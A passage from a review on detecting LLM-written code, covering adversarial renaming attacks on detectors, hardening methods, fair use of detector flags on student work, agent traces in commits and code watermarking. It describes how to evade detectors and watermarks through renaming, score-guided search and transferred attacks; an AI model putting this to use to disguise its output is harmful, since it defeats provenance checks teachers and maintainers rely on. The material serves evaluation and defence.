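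These tests therefore measure how well CodeGPTSensor+ handles edits that worked on its predecessor. This is useful because someone might disguise code with a tool built for an older version, and most students who rename variables by hand never see the detector's score. But Yin and colleagues report no attack designed against the hardened detector itself (an adaptive attack), and no later study seems to have tried one, so the success rate of MIST against CodeGPTSensor+ is unknown.

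Research on related models suggests that it could be much higher than an accuracy of 0.969 implies. In *ALIBI* (2026), a fixed misleading comment reversed between 2.6% and 17.3% of four vulnerability detectors' correct findings, and an attacker that adapted its comments to each detector's reasoning did substantially better. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) describes a prose detector whose developers attacked it with full access to its internals and reversed 99.3% of its verdicts, although the resulting text no longer read naturally.

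### A retest of the hardened detector

The tester should choose the final version of the hardened detector and its threshold before running any attack, and change neither afterward. Yin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't limit false alarms. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds meant to flag 1% of human files, then ran four versions of their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The versions flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these files, so a threshold can keep false alarms below its target on real projects. But the rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate, so the tester should report each language separately.

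The most important step is to run every attack again from the beginning, with the hardened detector's scores guiding the search. If the settings match those of the original experiment, the tester can compare the results with MIST's success rates against the old detector. On Python, a fall from 60% to 50% would suggest that training had mostly replaced the detector's old weaknesses with new ones, while a fall to 5% would be a real improvement. The attacker should also know how the developers hardened the detector and should try edits that the training left out, such as splitting functions.

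The tester should keep one whole family of edits out of training. Leaving out MOAA while training on MIST is too easy, for the reason given above. A harder test would train one copy of the detector only on renamed code and attack it with structural edits, then do the reverse with another copy. An adaptive attack is still needed. *CodeSentinel* (2026) reports both kinds of test for a tool that looks for malicious instructions hidden in code. Leaving one type of attack out of development lowered the tool's performance only modestly on average, but one adaptive attack lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.66.

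CodeGPTSensor+ also needs a test on code from newer models, because all its LLM samples came from GPT-3.5. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran such a test on their own detector. It uses two LoRA-tuned copies of a small code model, one trained on LLM code and the other on human code, and compares the probabilities they give to each token:

*sₜ* = log *p*_LLM(token) − log *p*_human(token)

If the LLM copy gives a variable name a probability of 0.20 and the human copy gives it 0.05, the token contributes log 4, or 1.39. The file's score is the average over all its tokens. The training code came from four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On files written from a specification, the detector had a macro-F1 of 0.891 for those models and 0.894 for four models that were not in its training data. CodeBERT, trained on the same data, fell from 0.722 to 0.649. Xu, Liu and colleagues didn't search for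 edits that would fool their detector, so a full retest would also have to try adversarial edits on the new models' code.

False positives need their own line in the results, as the Java figures for CodeGPTSensor+ show.

If the retest finds edits that still evade the detector, the developers can train it on those too and test again. Each test needs fresh attacks and fresh code, since the detector has now been trained on the old ones.

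### Removing what an editor can change cheaply

Normalisation rewrites every program in a standard form before the detector reads it. A formatter sets the layout, and placeholders replace the names:

```python
def total_price(prices, tax_rate):     # original
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)

def f(a, t):                           # after renaming
    s = sum(a)
    return s * (1 + t)

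def v0(v1, v2):                        # either one, normalised
    v3 = sum(v1)
    return v3 * (1 + v2)
```

Since both versions become the same text, they must get the same score. Even an editor who knows exactly how the detector works cannot change that by searching for new names. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, but normalisation guarantees it only for the edits it undoes. Moving a constant into a new variable near the top of this function would add a placeholder and renumber the later ones, so one structural edit could change much of the text. Using a single placeholder for every name avoids the renumbering but makes `a - b` and `b - a` identical.

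Writing a reliable normaliser takes care. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, built one for Python to study whether LLMs recognise their own code. It deletes comments, docstrings and type annotations, renames local variables and parameters, and regenerates the layout from the syntax tree. Their first version left some nested functions and parameters with their old names, and the next one broke imports inside functions. The final version didn't lower the share of programs that passed their tests. A detector's normaliser can also mask the names of public functions, because nobody has to run its output.

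Barkhordar and Thapa found that, after normalisation, LLMs mostly did no better than chance at identifying which model had written a solution, but a trained classifier could still tell most pairs of models apart. They compared LLMs with each other, so this is only indirect evidence that human and LLM code would remain distinguishable.

### What normalisation costs

Names, comments and layout are easy to change, but they also help a detector identify honest samples and unedited LLM code. Ignoring layout seems to hurt detection the least. Removing all formatting lowered the AUC of Xu, Liu and colleagues' detector by 0.035, and a classifier that used only whitespace reached an AUC of just 0.60 on their files. Indentation and blank lines were much stronger cues in Nirob's data, so the effect of ignoring layout depends on the dataset.

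When Xu, Liu and colleagues removed comments, the AUC fell only from 0.837 to 0.802, but recall at a threshold that flagged 1% of human files fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Someone who needs few false alarms would therefore lose more than half of the detections. In *LLMSniffer*, by contrast, deleting comments was part of the combination that improved detection on GPTSniffer's data, possibly because it stopped the network from relying on accidental cues in the comments. To find out which effect will dominate, developers have to train the detector with and without comments and test both versions on code from other sources.

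The effect of masking names on accuracy is less well measured. Descriptive function names were among the clearest signs of ChatGPT's code in HMCorp, so masking them probably lowers a detector's accuracy on that dataset.

### A consistency loss instead of full masking

Chauhan and Nur, who entered the SemEval contest for the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), looked for a compromise. They trained their UniXcoder detector on three views of each program. One is the original. In another, the placeholders `ID`, `STR` and `NUM` replace all names, strings and numbers. The remaining view has scraps of ordinary text mixed into some samples, because a third of the contest's test samples combined code and prose. Their loss is

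*L* = cross-entropy + λ · SymKL(*p*, *q*_masked) + (λ/2) · SymKL(*p*, *q*_mixed)

*p* is the detector's pair of probabilities (human and LLM) for the original, the two *q*s are its probabilities for the other views, and λ sets how much disagreement matters. SymKL is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

SymKL(*p*, *q*) = Σₖ (*pₖ* − *qₖ*) log(*pₖ*/*qₖ*)

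If the detector gives the original a 99% probability of being LLM-generated and the masked version 60%, the penalty is 1.63. If the masked version gets 95%, the penalty is 0.07, and if the two probabilities are equal, it is zero. This trains the network to rely more on cues that survive masking. Chauhan and Nur also hid a random 15% of tokens during training so that the network couldn't depend on any one of them.

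When the detector classifies a program, it averages the raw scores of all three views, so names still affect the result. Suppose the masked view scores +2, where positive means LLM-generated, and renaming moves each of the other two from +6 to −6. The average drops from 4.7 to −3.3 and the verdict changes. Using only the masked view would prevent this.

The evidence for the consistency loss is thin. Removing it lowered macro-F1 from 0.993 to 0.988, but Chauhan and Nur measured this on validation code that resembled the training data. They expected a larger effect on unfamiliar code but did not test for it, and they did not test the effect of renaming identifiers. Even with less dependence on names, their complete system wrongly flagged 24% of the human-written samples in its test set.

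### Abstention

A detector can also decline to give a verdict when the evidence is weak, usually when its score falls in a middle range such as 5% to 95%. Abstaining would not have helped with the two Java functions that Yin and colleagues print, because the detector's scores were very close to 0% or 100% both before and after the edit.

A detector that flags code only when the evidence is very strong raises fewer false alarms but misses most LLM code. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a rule that flags a sample if more than 30% of its lines look like ordinary prose. On the training data, the rule flagged 10.3% of LLM samples and 0.1% of human ones. At these rates, if an LLM wrote 5% of the programs in a collection, about 84% of the flagged programs would be LLM-generated. Someone could also evade the rule by deleting the prose.

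A detector could also check several randomly renamed copies of a program and abstain if the verdicts differ. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) uses a related idea for tasks such as finding defects. Its method, ENBECOME, makes random behaviour-preserving edits to each input and combines the model's outputs. Changing a small number of identifiers, 1.63 on average, provably cannot alter the combined result. MIST's successful attacks on CodeGPTSensor changed only 6% to 9% of identifiers, or about one name in a function with 15, so this small guarantee might stop some of them. It would not cover a student who renames every variable, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a detector of LLM code.

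### Ensembles and query limits

An ensemble combines several detectors, for example one that reads the original code and one that reads only normalised code. Its benefit depends on the rule for combining them. If both must flag a program, false alarms fall, as they did for Stack Exchange's prose detectors when several had to agree, but an editor needs to evade only one. If either can flag it, the editor has to evade both, but two detectors that each flag 1% of human programs could together flag up to 2%.

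A detection service can make automated searches harder by limiting queries. A limit of 100 per program would stop few of MIST's attacks, but a limit of 10 would end most of them before MIST had tried its first 30 versions. Some of MOAA's quickest attacks might succeed even with a limit of 10. The service could also return only the verdict and withhold the score, because MIST uses small changes in the score to choose its next edit.

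Neither measure stops someone from practising on another detector. Yin and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could train a copy and try edits on it without limit. How often edits that fool one code detector would also fool another is unknown, but attacks have carried over between models in code search. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, attacks prepared on the open model CodeT5+ lowered one measure of retrieval quality for the commercial model Voyage-code-3 from 86.9 to 61.3. A retest should therefore include edits prepared on a copy and submitted to the hardened detector only once.

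## Using a detector's score on student work

When a detector flags a student's program, the teacher has to decide what to do next. Recall and the false positive rate describe how a detector handles programs whose authors the tester already knows. The teacher needs something else, the probability that an LLM wrote this program now that the detector has flagged it. Bayes' rule gives that probability:

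P(LLM | flag) = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *r* is the recall, *f* is the false positive rate, and *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all submissions that an LLM wrote.

### A class of 300

DroidDetect-Large had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 2% on code made to look human. If LLMs wrote 60 of 300 submissions, so that *b* is 0.20, a detector with those rates would flag about 55 of the 60 LLM programs and 5 of the 240 human ones, and about 92% of its flags would be right.

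In 2025, GPTZero flagged 10% of the same kind of LLM code and 47% of human code. At those rates, in a set of 60 LLM programs and 240 human ones, it would flag 6 LLM programs and about 113 human ones. Only 5% of its flags would be correct, so a flag would be evidence that a person wrote the program. Of the 181 programs it didn't flag, 54 (30%) would be LLM-written.

The calculation is quicker in odds. Before anyone runs a detector, the odds that an LLM wrote a given submission are 60 to 240, or 0.25. A flag multiplies these odds by *r*/*f*. This ratio is 46 for the better detector, which raises the odds to 11.5 to 1, and 0.21 for the worse one, which lowers them to about 1 to 19.

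The base rate matters too. This table uses the better detector throughout.

| LLM share of 300 submissions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 6 | 32% |
| 5% | 14 | 6 | 71% |
| 20% | 55 | 5 | 92% |
| 46% | 127 | 3 | 98% |

Flags become more trustworthy as LLM use spreads, but an honest student's risk stays at 2% in every row.

Teachers rarely know the base rate, which is the share of submissions written by LLMs. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) reports a survey of a class of about 120 in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Of 49 valid respondents, 28% admitted using AI to write code for an assignment that did not allow it. The survey was a small pilot, and students who had cheated may have been less willing to answer. It also counted students who had done this even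 once, so the base rate could be much lower than 28%.

### The risk over ten assignments

If an honest student hands in ten programs during a course, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In a class of 240 honest students, the detector would flag about 44 at least once.

The errors are probably not independent, because the same person wrote all ten programs. A student whose habits look like an LLM's in the second week will probably still have them in the ninth. In the extreme case, the detector flags the same five honest students every time and never flags the other 235. Fewer students are at risk, but each of the five collects ten flags, which a teacher could easily mistake for overwhelming proof. A second flag would multiply the odds by another 46 if the errors were independent, but it adds almost nothing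 if the student's style caused the first.

Errors can also cluster by assignment. A task with only a few natural solutions, or with a lot of supplied code, might produce dozens of false alarms in one week.

### Who escapes and who gets flagged

Weak robustness makes a detector less fair as well as less accurate. Suppose half of the 60 LLM users disguise their code, and the detector catches only 10% of the disguised programs. Correct flags fall from 55 to 31, while wrong flags stay at 5, so the share of flags that are wrong rises from 8% to 14%. The LLM users it still catches are mostly those who didn't know how to disguise their code or didn't bother.

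A detector can flag an honest student's work because ordinary renaming, tidying and automatic formatting can all change the detector's verdict. Starter code supplied by the teacher can also trigger the detector, and it is part of every submission. A teacher can remove the starter code before running the detector and, if the course uses a formatter, test the detector on formatted programs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also warn that using a single threshold for all programming languages puts people who write in the less common ones at a disadvantage. They found far more false alarms among highlighted lines and blocks than among verdicts on whole files. The highlighting is therefore less reliable than the overall score, though a teacher may mistake a few highlighted lines for the evidence behind it.

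Most research on bias against non-native English speakers concerns essays. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that detectors consistently misclassified these writers' work as AI-generated but did not do so with native writers' work. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, repeats the commonly quoted finding that seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. A common explanation is that a smaller vocabulary makes writing more predictable. But *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were, on average, less predictable than those by native speakers. The bias therefore depends on the language and the detector.

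No published study seems to have measured this bias in detectors of LLM-generated code. Programs contain English mainly in names and comments, so the effect could be smaller than in essays. Its direction is also uncertain. A student's code would look unlike most LLM output if the comments were in Turkish, but might look more like it if the student had put them through a translation program.

Evidence on beginners is just as limited, but false alarms are a concern because introductory courses often require explanatory comments, which triggered them on AICD Bench. A university could check both groups by running the detector on old submissions, though small groups give only rough estimates.

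### A six-year study of one course

The largest study in an actual programming course used hand-written rules instead of a neural detector. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42,695 homework submissions from six spring terms (2020 and 2022 to 2026) of a C programming course at Purdue University. Its program, also called Argus, adds points for C features that the course hasn't taught and for unusual style. It also checks the history of each student's work, which the university's server saves every time the student runs the tests. It counts 30 or more new lines added at 15 or more lines a minute as a suspicious burst.

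For each feature, Argus subtracts a baseline set by how often the feature appears in the work of the students who use it least. If the starter code contains a feature, every student's work has it, so it doesn't count against anyone. A neural detector that scores each file alone doesn't make this correction.

The average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, and rose to 4.2 in 2025 and 11.9 in 2026. The low scores before ChatGPT suggest that the rules rarely match ordinary student work. But the highest scores in earlier terms were 40 to 45. If any of those came from 2020 or 2022, an honest student with the same score would have ranked high on the 2026 list.

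In 2026, three staff members separately reviewed the students with the highest detector scores and then agreed on each case. They judged the evidence of LLM use strong enough to pursue for 267 (45.7%) of the 584 students who took the first midterm. These students averaged 61.9% on supervised written exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. Students flagged on one assignment averaged 69.4%, and those flagged on five averaged 59.0%.

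The exam results are good evidence that Argus and its reviewers picked out a group that had learned less. They do not prove that LLM use caused the difference, because students who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask an LLM for help. They also cannot settle an individual case. The two groups' medians were only about ten points apart, so many flagged students must have done better than many unflagged ones.

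The reviewers found innocent explanations for the scores of four of the 150 highest-scoring students. Some had pasted code or comments from the assignment description, and others used advanced features coherently throughout, as an experienced programmer would. Four in 150 is not a false positive rate, because the reviewers knew that these students had high scores and nobody had an independent record of who wrote the code.

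Racovan and colleagues use the score to decide whose work to read first, and never treat a high score as evidence of misconduct. In their informal comparison, review took a median of 1.5 minutes per student with Argus and more than 10 minutes without it.

### Comparing submissions with each other

Plagiarism detectors such as MOSS and JPlag compare the programs in a class with one another. JPlag reduces each program to a sequence of structural elements, such as "loop start" and "assign", and looks for long runs that two programs share. It discards names, so renaming variables doesn't affect the result.

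Comparing submissions with each other can expose LLM-generated programs because they tend to be similar. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, had GPT-4 write 50 solutions for each of three Java assignments. The median similarity between two GPT-4 solutions was 20% to 33%, depending on the assignment, compared with 0% to 6% between two students' solutions.

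For one assignment, a tic-tac-toe game, researchers mixed 50 GPT-4 programs with about 600 by students and ranked all 220,780 pairs by similarity, using a version of JPlag that can join matches separated by small differences. A teacher who read only the top 158 pairs would have seen 45 of the 50 GPT-4 programs at least once, and the top 711 pairs included all 50.

Such a good result depends on having many LLM programs in the class. Fifty programs form 1,225 pairs, but five form only 10, and if only one student uses an LLM, there is no other LLM program to match. A teacher can partly fix this by generating some solutions, ideally with the models that students use, and adding them to the comparison. GPT-4 is now old, and students who use different models may produce less similar code.

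Evidence from real classes is less encouraging. In a Purdue course where staff flagged 267 students in 2026, MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) explains that an LLM's solution can look unique within a class because it matches no known source. This is consistent with the JPlag experiment, since a similarity of 20% to 33% is high only compared with unrelated student programs, and a teacher looking for near-copies would ignore it.

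Better matching helps a little. In *Same Same But Different*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) rewrote programs into a standard structure before comparing them. This step and the method for joining matches together raised the median similarity between GPT-4's tic-tac-toe programs to 29%, about 20 percentage points above the median for students' programs.

A teacher can examine a match by reading the two programs side by side, but the match doesn't establish whether both students used the same LLM, one copied from the other, or both followed an example from a lecture. Sağlam and Schmid insist that a person must always make the final judgement.

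### What universities did in 2025 and 2026

Several universities have dropped AI detection, but their decisions mostly concerned Turnitin, which checks written work for plagiarism and, optionally, for AI use. These decisions are evidence of how institutions handle detector scores, but they provide little evidence of how accurate code detectors are.

The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025. Its notice, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, cites research on AI detectors' unreliability and their bias against students whose first language isn't English.

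Washington State University cancelled its Turnitin AI detection software in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors that the software had checked 148,547 pieces of work in one term, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. That calculation assumes that people wrote all of the work. If LLMs had written 20% of it, the number would be about 1,190. Davis also listed six other American research universities that had banned the software in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and the University of Washington.

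Many instructors at WSU objected. Their letter, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, notes that the university already prohibited accusations based on a detector alone. Some had used a flag only as a reason to investigate further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. They asked what would replace the tool, especially in online courses that can't easily move to supervised exams. According to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), many of them found it useful for a preliminary review.

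The best case for keeping a detector is that a teacher can't read 300 programs closely, and a score with a known error rate is a better way to choose which ones to read than chance or a hunch. But WSU's records, as reported by Davis, show that 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended with the student found not responsible, because the instructor had submitted a detector's result without other evidence. Those students avoided a penalty but still had to go through a hearing.

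Fresno State, in California, has kept AI detection on by default during a pilot. It tells staff to treat the report as a starting point and to talk with the student before making assumptions. Students see their scores only if the instructor shares them. Davis criticised the same arrangement at WSU because students could not raise a problem before the instructor saw the report.

In Britain, Newcastle, Westminster and Southampton will stop using Turnitin altogether when their contracts end, partly because of false alarms. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* that Newcastle and Southampton were also worried about student work being used for AI purposes. Turnitin replied that it does not train a generative model, only a classifier that identifies text likely to be AI-written. Westminster said that the plagiarism checker was largely ineffective against generative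 AI and called AI detectors "probabilistic rather than conclusive."

Dropping a detector doesn't solve the problem of students submitting AI-generated work. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, describes research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE. Based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, the researchers concluded that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort.

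### Other evidence of how a student worked

An edit history shows how a program was written, which the finished file doesn't. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, trained a classifier on features such as the size of each insertion and the share of code later deleted. It misclassified only 1 of 219 real programming sessions as one where someone had pasted in a whole AI solution and polished it.

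Davalos and Zhang had no recordings of people doing this, so they simulated 150 sessions. The real sessions were short lab tasks rather than coursework. Because there were only 219 of them, the true error rate could be as high as 2.5%. The classifier often confused unaided work with ordinary AI-assisted work, which Davalos and Zhang consider desirable because many courses allow some assistance. They note that a student could evade the classifier by retyping an AI solution at a natural pace. An honest student could look suspicious after drafting in another editor, dictating or pasting a template.

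Pasting alone is weak evidence of cheating. In a collection of student keystrokes from 2019 that Davalos and Zhang also examined, only 0.2% of the records had an insertion of more than 100 characters. But *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports that students in one introductory course pasted 61.0% of their characters in autumn 2024, when the course did not allow AI, and 68.1% after it did. Some of the pasting in 2024 may have been unauthorised AI use, but a rule that treated all of it as misconduct would be hard to defend, because students also move their own code around.

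Recording students has its own drawbacks. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed an introductory course of 158 students who had to use Provena, which records keystrokes and marks which parts of a program a student typed or pasted. Of the 73 whose answers they analysed, 70% would be happy to keep using it, and some valued it as proof of their own work. But only 56% said they understood what it collected, and one worried that Provena might flag their code "if I get the code right the first try."

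Some students believed they could get past Provena by typing an AI solution by hand. An earlier analysis of the same course found that most students with highly suspicious submissions had typed their code, but had spent little time on it and written it straight from top to bottom. Tran and colleagues also describe an older logging tool whose plagiarism check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with pasted starter code. Provena's accuracy had not yet been tested, so instructors did not use it to accuse anyone.

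Other tools record the student's conversations with AI. *Editrail* (2026) presents a system that shows a student's edits on a timeline next to their chats with ChatGPT and coding assistants. A teacher can see whether the student reworked the AI's code or left it unchanged, which is more useful for teaching than a label of "human" or "LLM". The system can't show help from an assistant on a phone or another computer.

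A conversation about the code instead tests whether the student understands it. In the course that allowed AI, students had code review interviews, and their keystrokes and working time did not fall. Ten-minute interviews take 50 hours for 300 students, or 10 hours for 60 flagged students.

| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent reason for a bad result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Code arrived in large blocks or with little revision | Drafting elsewhere, pasted templates | Slow retyping |
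| Similar submissions | Two programs may share a source | Starter code, few possible solutions | A lone LLM user has no match |
| Oral explanation | The student doesn't understand the code | Nerves, or weeks since writing it | A student can study LLM code beforehand |
| Supervised test | The student can't do similar work alone | Illness, exam anxiety | It doesn't reveal who wrote the homework |

Oral explanations and supervised tests are weak evidence of authorship, but they measure what a programming course is meant to teach. An instructor who bases most of the grade on them has less need to know who wrote each homework program.

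### From a flag to a decision

A teacher who still wants to use a detector could follow this procedure:

1. Before the course starts, tell students what AI use the rules allow, which detector the course uses and what data it records. Offer them a way to keep an edit history.
2. Test the detector on the course's own submissions from before November 2022, with starter code removed and the threshold fixed. Check the false alarms for each assignment and, where numbers allow, for each group of students. If more than 2% of honest programs get flagged, don't use it.
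3. Grade the work before looking at any scores.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the scores read the flagged programs mixed with some unflagged ones. Look for ordinary explanations, such as an example from a lecture or a student's previous experience.
5. If concerns remain, look at the edit history, the student's earlier work and similar submissions.
6. Invite the student to explain the program and make a small change to it. Invite some unflagged students too, so that an invitation isn't an accusation. Show the student all the evidence, including the score, and ask about it.
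7. Start a misconduct case only if the other evidence would justify one with the score left out.
8. Record how many flags turned out to have innocent explanations, and stop using the detector if they become common.

Under this procedure, a teacher can use a score as a reason to read a program closely or talk with its author, but not to lower a grade or make up for missing evidence at a hearing. Ten flags for the same student aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. A program that isn't flagged may still be LLM-generated, since the student may have edited the code.

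## Checking where code in a repository came from

Unlike a teacher, who can ask a student to explain a program, someone checking a repository may have thousands of files and no author to ask. They can often use other evidence, such as records left by coding tools. The purpose of the check determines how reliable that evidence has to be.

### When an average is enough

Measuring how much AI a group of projects uses requires only an average over many files, and the measurer can correct for known errors. If a detector flags a share *q* of the files, with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the estimated share of LLM-written files is

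(*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the detector flags 14% of files, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the estimated share of LLM-generated files is 12%. This estimate can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, but the error rates have to hold for these particular files. If the false positive rate on them is 0.10 instead, the estimate drops to about 6%.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) warn in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that developers commit generated code with little inspection and later models then train on it, so its flaws can spread. Keeping LLM output out of training data requires classifying every file, but only the resulting collection matters. Losing a few human-written files does little harm, so a low threshold for flagging files as generated makes sense. Using only code from before LLMs avoids the problem altogether but leaves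 out newer languages and libraries.

Security teams need to decide which files to read first. A detector's misses are harmless if the team eventually reads every file, but serious if it skips the files the detector passed. Results from Improta and colleagues give a reason to doubt that teams should always read LLM code first. They paired 787,562 human functions with LLM versions written from the same descriptions, then ran automatic checks for security flaws. The LLM versions had more flaws, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, the human functions had more of the severe memory errors. The LLM functions were about half as long as the human ones and weren't written within a real project, so the comparison may not hold for code that an agent writes inside one.

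Tracing a licence problem requires knowing which model wrote a particular file, so labelling the file "LLM" is not specific enough. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) point out in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* that holding a provider liable for copied code requires proof that the code came from that provider's model. Investigators also need to identify the model after a security incident, when they want to find other code from the same model release.

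An employer checking an applicant's code also has to judge a single file, usually with no earlier work or edit history to compare it with. Choi and colleagues include employers among those who might send code to a watermark-checking service. As in a course, though, a short supervised exercise would be better evidence of what the applicant can do.

### Records that coding tools leave

In Git, the most widely used version-control system, each commit holds a set of changes, a message, and the author's name and email address. Coding agents are LLM-based programs that edit files and run commands, and some commit under their own bot accounts. Others add a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the message, such as `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>`. An agent may also work on a branch (a separate line of development) with a name like `codex/fix-login`. Branch names are easy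 to lose because Git does not store them in commits and many projects delete branches after merging.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, published a census of such traces in June 2026. They used World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts, and searched snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They did not use branch names, but looked for four other kinds of trace:

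- the email addresses of bot accounts
- signatures in commit messages, including trailers
- tags in authors' names, such as the `(aider)` that marks work done with the tool Aider
- configuration files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`

They then checked samples of the matches by hand. The paper gives a total of 495 labels, although its groups add up to 485.

| Trace | Correct matches, October 2025 | Correct matches, April 2026 |
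|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| Message signature | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Tag in author's name | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92.0% of 50 |

One search for the author name "Claude" mostly matched human authors named Claude. The samples contained roughly 8 to 30 matches per agent, regardless of how many commits the agent had made, so percentages from the samples don't give the share of errors in the overall totals.

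The October 2025 snapshot contained 850,157 commits with traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for its bot account alone found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Another 886,122 commits followed between December 2025 and April 2026.

During those months, 315,426 projects had at least one commit that the census attributed to an agent. In these projects, agents' share of commits, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The share across all open-source projects must have been lower, since this calculation excludes projects with no agent commits. Khosravani and Mockus also report that Claude Code made half of the attributed commits in the latest snapshot, but that comparison omits GitHub Copilot's agent, which had led the October count with 1,127,201.

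### What the records miss

Many tools leave no trace in commits. When Copilot completes a line in an editor, the programmer commits it under their own name. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had a Copilot configuration file, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any sign of Copilot. The editors Cursor and Windsurf left no detectable traces in commits.

Merging can erase traces of an agent's work. In a squash merge, the project combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit, which may keep neither the agent's name nor its trailer. Khosravani and Mockus think this explains why they found only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, when a separate census had found 814,522 Codex pull requests. Claude Code showed the opposite pattern, with 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests.

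Configuration files help identify projects that used a coding agent without crediting it in commits, but a project can have such a file without using the agent. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit attributed to Claude. The others may have used Claude without attributing any commits to it, or may not have used it at all.

For these reasons, Khosravani and Mockus treat their counts as a lower bound. The bound isn't strict, because wrong matches push the counts up, but the missed commits probably far outnumber the wrong matches. A trailer is also plain text that anyone can delete or forge. Finding no trace is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the code. A trailer also describes the whole commit, even though a person may have written part of it.

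### How a code watermark works

A watermark is part of the code itself, so it can survive a squash merge. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SWEET, a code watermark based on WLLM, an earlier one for prose. Before the LLM chooses each token, WLLM uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It then raises the green tokens' scores so that the LLM is more likely to choose them. Someone with the key can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

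Doing this at every position can break a program. Suppose the LLM gives an opening bracket a probability of 99%, and the bracket is red while all the alternatives are green. Adding 3 to the green scores, a setting that Lee and colleagues used, multiplies the weight of each green token by about 20. The chance of choosing another token instead of the bracket rises from 1% to 17%.

SWEET therefore promotes green tokens only where the LLM has a real choice. It measures choice by entropy:

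*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. In the bracket example, entropy is about 0.06 if there is only one alternative. If the LLM is choosing among four equally likely variable names, entropy is 1.39. With a threshold of 1.2, SWEET would watermark the name but not the bracket. If two of the four names are green, watermarking raises the chance of a green choice from 50% to 95%.

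The detector counts green tokens at the high-entropy positions and calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of positions counted, *g* is the number of green tokens among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result is how many standard deviations *g* is above the number expected by chance.

With *T* = 100 and γ = 0.5, an unwatermarked program would have about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. If a program has 70, *z* is 4, and only about 1 in 25,000 unwatermarked programs would score that high. If someone then replaces 60 of the 100 tokens with others that are green half the time, the expected count falls to 58 (28 from the surviving tokens and 30 from the new ones), so *z* is 1.6. About 1 in 15 unwatermarked programs would score at least that high, which is too many to justify an accusation.

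Short programs have the same problem even without editing. If only 25 tokens are counted and 70% of them are green, *z* is 2. The human solutions in Lee and colleagues' three main test sets averaged 57 tokens, and the detector would count only some of them.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, SWEET's watermark detector identified 83.5% of the watermarked programs while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of human-written ones. Watermarking lowered the share of generated programs that passed their tests only from 33.4% to 32.6%. On data-science tasks, the detector identified just 38.4% of watermarked programs. It also needs the original LLM or a similar one to calculate entropy, and it works best with the original prompt, which an investigator rarely has.

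### Watermarks after editing

SWEET puts much of its signal in variable names, which make up a large part of the high-entropy positions and are the easiest for an editor to change. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable, the AUC fell to about 0.8. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting comments also weakens existing code watermarks considerably.

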